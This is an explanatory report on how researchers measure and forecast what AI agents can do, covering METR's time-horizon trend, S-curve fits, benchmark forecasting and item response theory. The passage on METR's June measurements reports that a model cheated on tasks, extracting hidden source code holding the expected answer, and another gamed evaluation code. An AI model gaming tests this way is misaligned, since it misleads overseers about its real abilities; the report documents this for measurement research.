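# Theories for predicting what AI agents can accomplish

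## What would a theory of agent performance have to explain?

A theory of agent performance would explain why AI agents succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and use that explanation to predict how they will do on new tasks. Ideally, it would also cover agents that developers have not built yet. No accepted theory does this. Researchers have partial theories borrowed from educational testing, reliability engineering, economics and computer science, and several trend lines that forecasters extend into the future. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that deep learning as a whole, the technique behind today's language models, also has few theories whose predictions hold up far from the conditions in which researchers first tested them.

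### Agents, scaffolds and chances of success

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps toward a goal, using tools and seeing the results. A chatbot asked why a program crashes gives one answer. An agent built on the same model can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, and continue this way for hours. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, defines agents similarly in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for independent testers. Under its definition, an agent uses tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to accomplish the task.

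A language model on its own only produces text. Software called the scaffold turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. It supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts (instructions) and control loop. A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

The scaffold can matter a great deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions, which call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points, and one scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, so the exact size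 is uncertain. A larger gap appears in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports tests on unfamiliar puzzle games. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the model's own notes and 98.6% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. (The score there reflects how few actions the agent needs compared with people, so it is not a plain success rate.)

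Testers also choose a budget, usually a cap on the tokens (fragments of words) that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this cap on hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model had an 80% chance of completing rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours, with no change to the model.

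Even when the tester fixes all of this, results vary from run to run. An agent might pass one task in 90% of attempts and another in 50%. Whether a given success rate means the agent can do the task depends on how many attempts need to succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters to a company that lets an agent issue refunds. The same agent will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can check three answers and keep the one that works.

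Capability means an agent's chance of success on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. This chance depends on the agent, the task, the scaffold and the budget, so a score reported without them is hard to interpret.

Elicitation is the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools and budget to bring out a model's best performance. They may give the model a command line, ask it to plan before acting, generate several answers and keep the best, or set several copies to criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computing power used to make the model. This is a problem for anyone building a theory, because if testers worked harder on this year's model than on last year's, part of the apparent progress comes from their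 effort rather than from the model.

A theory would also have to explain why AI capabilities are uneven. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them "jagged". Systems that answered graduate-level science questions still miscounted the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. Individual weaknesses may disappear with the next model, but the pattern is still a problem for any theory that measures difficulty only by how hard people find a task.

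### Two curves through the same two points

Suppose a tester sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds that an agent solves 89% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. The tester has no four-hour tasks. How well would the agent do on a four-hour task?

One approach is to assume that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, however long it has been working. If each hour halves the chance that it has avoided such a mistake, its chance of completing a four-hour task is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

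Another standard curve, an S-shaped one used in educational testing, assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. Here the odds fall from about 8 to 1 in favour at ten minutes to 1 to 1 at one hour, a factor of about 2.25 per doubling. Four hours is two doublings beyond one hour, so the odds there are about 5 to 1 against, or a 16% chance of success.

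Both curves match both measurements and barely differ between those two points. For half-hour tasks, the constant-risk curve predicts a 71% success rate and the S-shaped curve 69%, a gap that few tests are large enough to detect. The curves separate quickly for tasks longer than those measured. At eight hours, the constant-risk curve predicts 0.4% and the S-shaped curve 8%. On four-hour tasks, someone who can easily check the results would need about six attempts per success if the S-shaped curve is right, and sixteen if the risk is constant.

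The tester could build some four-hour tasks and run the agent on them. Twenty attempts would yield about one success if the constant-risk curve is right and about three if the other is, so chance could easily obscure which curve is correct. A few hundred attempts would make this clear for four-hour tasks, but the same question would come up for forty-hour tasks, which cost far more to build, and again for next year's agent. Choosing a curve in advance requires some reason to think that agents fail in one way and not the other, and the two original measurements don't provide one.

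Jo and Wilson (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that anyone who treats a test score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what being capable means, usually without stating it. They also show that an evaluator's modelling assumptions can strongly affect the reported performance. On this view, the tester in the example picked a theory when choosing a curve.

### Trends, statistical models, mechanisms and theorems

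People make four kinds of claims about what agents can do, and evidence for one kind is often irrelevant to another.

A trend relates performance to the date, as in "the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every N months." Because a trend doesn't explain how agents work, it is easy to use but can't be used to predict when it might stop.

A statistical model relates performance to other measurable quantities, such as the length of a task or the size of an AI model, through a formula whose constants come from fitting past results. Both curves above are statistical models.

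A mechanism explains why the results come out as they do. The constant-risk curve suggests, but does not establish, a mechanism in which errors occur at a steady rate and the agent never recovers from them. To establish it, researchers would have to examine records of actual runs and find errors that follow this pattern.

A theorem holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, without being fitted to data. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that any agent in a certain class, whether a language model or a robot, must contain a model of its environment. Two numbers define the class: a failure rate, which limits how far an agent's chance of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's, and the maximum goal depth up to which that limit applies. The proof assumes for simplicity that the agent sees its whole environment and never acts at random,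 which is true of few working agents. More important for forecasting, the theorem assumes the agent is competent, so it does not predict whether the next agent will be competent.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on what AI far beyond human ability could do, suggests that theory alone may yield mainly negative results, and that these can be nearly vacuous in practice. Approximate methods often do very well on problems that would take too much computation to solve exactly. The paper favours starting from measurements and adding theory to them.

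### What Wright's law adds to Moore's law

Older technologies show what forecasters gain by moving from a trend to something deeper. Moore's law is best known as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Economists use the name more broadly for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Both versions base their predictions only on the date. Wright's law, proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936, instead uses cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Each doubling of that total cuts the cost by a constant percentage, a pattern that fits the history of aircraft manufacture. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

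Suppose each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20%, and total output doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, so Moore's law also holds, and no amount of cost data from such a period can show whether the cost depends on output or on time.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared laws for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They fitted each law to data from before a past date, then forecast the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law overshot, the other usually overshot too, by a similar amount.

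In ordinary times, Wright's law, the deeper regularity, predicts only slightly more accurately than Moore's law. It is more useful when production leaves its usual path. If factories close, Moore's law still implies cheaper goods next year, while Wright's law implies that progress stalls. Wright's law also implies that a government can bring costs down faster by buying more.

The Second World War provided nearly a clean test of what lowers production costs, because military demand largely set production and output no longer rose steadily over time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that production experience and outside technological progress both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions. But a formula that includes both inputs can still forecast badly when the data cannot separate their effects. Nagy and colleagues had tried such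 a formula, which fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on later data that they dropped it from their comparison.

The same problem is severe in AI. Computing power, training data, spending and elicitation have risen together for years, so a trend by date combines their effects and cannot show what would happen if one of them slowed.

Forecasts based on a mechanism can also be wrong. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) recalls an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who reasoned that computers would do well at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Deep learning then produced systems that perform many tasks without anyone writing or even knowing the rules. Erdil takes this as a warning against extrapolating from what AI can do today. He argues that extrapolation works well for the rate of progress on tasks AI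 can already do a little, but that for tasks it cannot do at all, forecasters should reason from what the task demands and from the resources of the human brain. The example also seems to be a warning about reasoning from first principles, because Frey and Osborne relied on a mechanism rather than on trends in past scores. Their mechanism was fairly accurate for the software of the time, and it failed because developers began to build systems in another way, which could also undermine a forecast made from first principles today.

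### Three tests for a theory

These cases suggest what to ask of each theory in the chapters that follow.

A theory of agent performance should predict how a known agent will do on unseen tasks. Those tasks must also be kept out of prompt tuning, because a tester who adjusts prompts on the tasks used for the final score will overstate the agent's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests reserving 20–30% of tasks for the final measurement. Reserved tasks still resemble the others, which makes results on them easier to predict. Predicting performance on four-hour tasks from results on ten-minute and one-hour tasks is harder and much more useful.

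A theory of agent performance should predict how well unseen agents will perform. Forecasting from a past date, as the cost studies did, approximates this reasonably well, but it is better to commit to a prediction before running the experiment. Starace did so, predicting that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. But among the three Claude models, excluding the spoiled runs, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Such predictions are rare. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of how models develop during training, argues that researchers describe trained models in great detail but seldom predict beforehand what a model will do. It adds that success on new data supports a theory's accuracy, while success in a new setting shows how widely the theory applies.

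Finally, a theory should include the conditions under which its predictions should fail. Wright's law does this by tying progress to production. The constant-risk curve could do it too, since it should fail for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, because a single error then no longer means the task fails. AISI's experiments provide some evidence that this condition matters. Larger budgets helped most where an agent could check its work, for instance by running code, while on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A success curve from coding tasks is therefore a weak basis for a forecast about medical advice, unless the theory behind it accounts for how likely the agent is to notice its mistakes.

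## What do current forecasts rely on?

Most published forecasts about AI agents extend a past trend, either in the length of the tasks that agents can complete or in their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Others combine the judgements of experts. The task-length trend is the most influential. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, which also uses the trend in its own safety assessments. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged the model to be a low-risk improvement in line with the trend, and its view of what would follow depended on the trend holding.

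### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete tasks as quickly as they can. It then assigns each task the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. For tasks that nobody has completed while being timed, it usually uses an estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have little or no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the code might be much faster.

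Agents then attempt each task, typically six to eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent it fits a success curve, which METR sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The formula gives the S-shaped curve from the earlier example of two curves through the same points. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

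The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of about 1.17, so its 80% horizon would be about 18 minutes.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks, and the chance on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty about whether an agent will succeed therefore comes from which task it gets. Horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

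The last step turns measurements into a forecast. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Forecasters then extend the line to future dates. Its only input is the release date. A later chapter covers why the horizon should grow exponentially.

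### One chart, several doubling times

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It then recalculated the doubling time over three periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
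|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row isn't an independent check, because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023.)

These differences change forecasts a lot. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new suite. A year later, the horizon would be about 19 hours if it doubles every 196 days, 37 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 93 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Even someone who trusts the chart completely has to decide how much of the past to use, and can't make that decision from the chart alone.

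The middle row also shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the task suite shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by about a fifth, because the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies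 every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks.

### Agents outgrow the tests

Even the larger suite soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite are that long, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

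That interval is too wide to distinguish between the forecasts in the table. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times give horizons of about 9, 11 and 15 hours for April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. All three are inside the interval.

When an agent's time horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. In an example from METR's note, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Changing all of its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though the hypothetical agent was strictly better. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable constants. Failures on a few very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Longer tasks would constrain the fit, but the suite has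 none over 30 hours.

Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Allowing for noise in the human times might lower it by another 25–40%, though the author was very unsure of that figure. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

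The note compared how well several curve shapes predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A curve with the same steepness for every agent did best, and several others did about as well as METR's own. Held-out tasks similar in length to those in the fit therefore do little to help choose a curve, yet the curves' estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

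By June, cheating was making horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. GPT-5.4 had already shown a smaller gap, with a horizon of 5.7 or 13 hours depending on the rule, as Smith reported in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

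To judge Sol's abilities, METR fell back on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It had taken a similar approach to Claude Mythos 5 earlier that month. METR (2026) ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities, and called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. These may well be the best judgements available, but because they rely partly on the trend, they give forecasters very little evidence about whether it still holds.

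METR's next attempt came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Their update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. METR also asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

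### Forecasting benchmark scores

Another approach is to predict scores on a particular benchmark. Scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores.

Two of the methods fit a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or the logarithm of its training compute. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the date or the compute, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models.

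The two-step methods have the practical advantage of using more data. There are few leading models, so there is little data on how the frontier moves over time. But the link between general capability and a benchmark score should be much the same for weaker models, so forecasters can fit the second step using those models too.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models, which they sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for leading models, in percentage points, were:

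| Starting point | One step | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Adding an intermediate step improved forecasts that started from the date, but going from compute through Elo was the worst method tested. The comparison uses very few leading models and test periods as short as two months. Its six benchmarks test reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following rather than work by agents. It therefore gives weak support for using the chosen method to forecast agents almost a year ahead, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks evidence over longer periods.

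Pimpale and colleagues forecast agent performance by predicting Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They used Elo because most leading models have a rating, while developers rarely disclose training compute. They made two forecasts for January 2026. The low one assumed a simple scaffold with little elicitation, and the high one used the best publicly reported results. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, the low forecast was 54% and the high one 87%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research engineering, they made only a low-elicitation forecast of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is the experts' level.

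The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close for one made most of a year ahead. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the prediction for January. But the low and high forecasts were 33 points apart, so elicitation mattered far more than the error in the trend. The Cybench forecast looks too low. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, although it allowed ten attempts at each challenge, which makes the comparison favorable to the model.

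RE-Bench is harder to compare because METR converts its scores to pass or fail in the time horizon suite. Opus 4.5 passed one of the suite's five RE-Bench tasks every time and the other four in 0% to 50% of attempts. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed those four in 86% to 100% of attempts, according to the table in METR's note. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval of nearly eight years. The jump between the two Claude models suggests that progress was faster than their central forecast, but it doesn't show when agents match the baseline.

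### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

Any smooth rise can turn out to be the first half of an S-curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's horizons might already be past the midpoint of one. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, after which growth on the curve slows.

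Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because they fitted their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes and then scored both curves by the same measure. METR fits its line to logarithms, so missing a one-minute horizon by half counts as much as missing a two-hour horizon by half. When errors are measured in minutes, the last few models almost entirely determine the result. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable constant, and neither curve was tested on models outside the data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is.

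METR has a good reply to forecasts that fit an S-curve to the data. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so small differences in the data can put the predicted ceiling almost anywhere. For the same reason, METR can't rule out a later slowdown.

The simple S-curve has failed, because later models have exceeded the ceiling it implies. A curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR had measured o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, from July, at 109 minutes, so a turning point in early June implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model in the paper's data, measured 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, but its interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours, so that result alone doesn't settle the matter. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the interval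 for Mythos Preview begins at 8.5 hours. Both results come from the revised suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about five and a half hours, still below both figures.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which treats an agent's horizon as the product of two technologies: the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason at length. Each follows its own S-curve, so a new technology can sustain overall growth while an older one levels off. In their fit, base models reached their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its turning point in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from the spring can't distinguish the two. By then, METR's suite no longer gave reliable readings for the best models. The November update is evidence against a plateau,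 since METR still found rapid growth on tasks that a computer can check, but it used a new set of tasks, so its results can't directly extend the old curve.

### What forecasters expected

People can also forecast without a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurate such forecasts are, collects them from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. Early in 2026, superforecasters expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May.

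Specialists have also struggled to forecast AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher described forecasts for 2026 that looked much too conservative a month later. At the time, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected faster-than-exponential growth. In August, commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench was about 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by the end of that month. The scenario's fastest curve also put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just been measured at 25 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still short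 of four hours in May 2026.

Expertise in a field may not make forecasts much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result doesn't establish that the two groups were equally good at predicting AI. The institute has since begun a three-year panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel should provide a larger record of predictions to compare with outcomes.

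### Tasks, drivers and elicitation

All of these forecasts assume that the tasks will still represent the work people care about. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, automatically scored software problems, and METR has long warned that agents do worse on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

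That gap alone doesn't invalidate the trend. METR expected horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A forecaster could correct for messy work lagging by a constant factor, but a widening gap means that the doubling time doesn't apply to messy work. However, this finding is based on only four months of data from one company.

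Even within METR's own tasks, multiplying the human time by ten may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for agents than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Forecasters also assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at its past rate. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their data came mostly from models that improved through larger initial training, just as developers were starting to train models to reason for longer. The drivers may now be changing again. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential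 RSI in 2027* (2026). If this is right, trends fitted to older models will underestimate progress. Outsiders can't check METR's finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A trend across models only makes sense if testers draw out each model's abilities about equally well. When METR moved its original tasks to different testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are within the margins of error, but o3's scores were significantly lower across tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, two popular coding scaffolds that produced much of the improvement programmers noticed during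 2025. METR does list both among the scaffolds it can choose from. Never using them would leave out progress that programmers get, but using them only for newer models would make the measured trend steeper.

The token budget matters at least as much. In the AI Security Institute's hacking experiments, a larger token cap lengthened one model's 80% horizon about sixfold. At a doubling time of 131 days, the same gain would otherwise take about eleven months of progress.

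## Can ability scores and task demands predict success?

The time-horizon approach describes an agent with a single number and a task with another, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers in educational testing have long done something similar with item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test takers' abilities and the difficulty of each question. AI researchers now use these models to predict which tasks an agent will complete.

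### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The agent's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

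An agent's ability and a task's difficulty are latent, so they can't be observed directly. An analyst estimates them from a table of passes and failures, with a row for each agent and a column for each task, by finding the values that make those results most likely. For 26 agents and 228 tasks, the Rasch model summarises 5,928 results in 254 numbers, one for each agent and each task. The agents don't all need to attempt the same tasks. An agent that attempts only hard tasks can still get a high ability score if other agents' results show that those tasks are hard.

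The Rasch model assumes that a more able agent has a better chance of success on every task. An agent with ability 2 has about 2.7 times the odds of success of an agent with ability 1, whether the task is to fix a bug or book a flight. The model therefore can't represent how one real AI system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination a, which controls how sharply it separates strong agents from weak ones:

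P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a task's discrimination, a, is 2, an agent with ability 1 has an 88% chance of success at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 2. If a is 0.5, its chances are 62% and 38%. If a is 0, every agent has a 50% chance, so results on that task can't be used to estimate ability. (METR's success curve has the same form, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of difficulty.) Discrimination doesn't account for jagged abilities either, because the more able agent still has the better chance on every task where a is above zero.

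Both versions can fill gaps in the table by predicting how an agent would do on a task that only other agents have tried. But they can't predict results for a task no agent has attempted or an agent nobody has tested, because they need results to estimate difficulty and ability. Those forecasts require another source of information, such as the content of the task.

### One score for many benchmarks

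The research group Epoch AI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. Models that have taken several benchmarks link them together, and by June 2026 Epoch AI had combined 41 benchmarks this way. Old and new models therefore get scores on one scale even if they never took the same test.

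The scale's zero and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, with medium reasoning effort, at 150. GPT-5 mini, also with medium effort, is rated 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, according to Epoch AI's data. In the formula, that gap comes entirely from the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness.

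Under the formula, two models with equal capability should get equal scores on any benchmark. The index can therefore be a good average over its benchmarks but a poor guide to which of two models will do a particular job better.

The index also can't forecast how an untested model will perform. Extending it into the future requires a trend line, which has the problems described earlier. It is also unclear whether a five-point gain represents the same amount of progress at 130 as at 170.

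### Rating what a task demands

Another approach replaces the single difficulty number with a profile of what a task requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) introduced a set of rated questions called ADeLe. Its 18 rubrics each rate one demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. A classic puzzle about a child's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

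GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with a consensus that five of the researchers reached after discussing their differences. Zhou and colleagues wanted levels to be comparable across rubrics, so they aimed for about a tenth as many people to be able to answer at each level as at the level below. They used this as a rule of thumb and did not calibrate it by testing people.

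They then measured each language model's abilities on the same scales. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher, and found the demand level at which the model had a 50% chance of success. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level was 4.3, and the model answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would cut its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

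These profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's ability scores on the reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands no more than level 2 on those scales, while OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 and sometimes 5. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy. GPQA demands less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge. A Rasch model would rate GPQA as slightly harder but would not show why.

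Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest estimated the chance of a correct answer from the question's 19 ratings, rather than simply subtracting demands from abilities. They compared this method with two predictors that used the question's text: another random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and a Llama model trained further to predict success.

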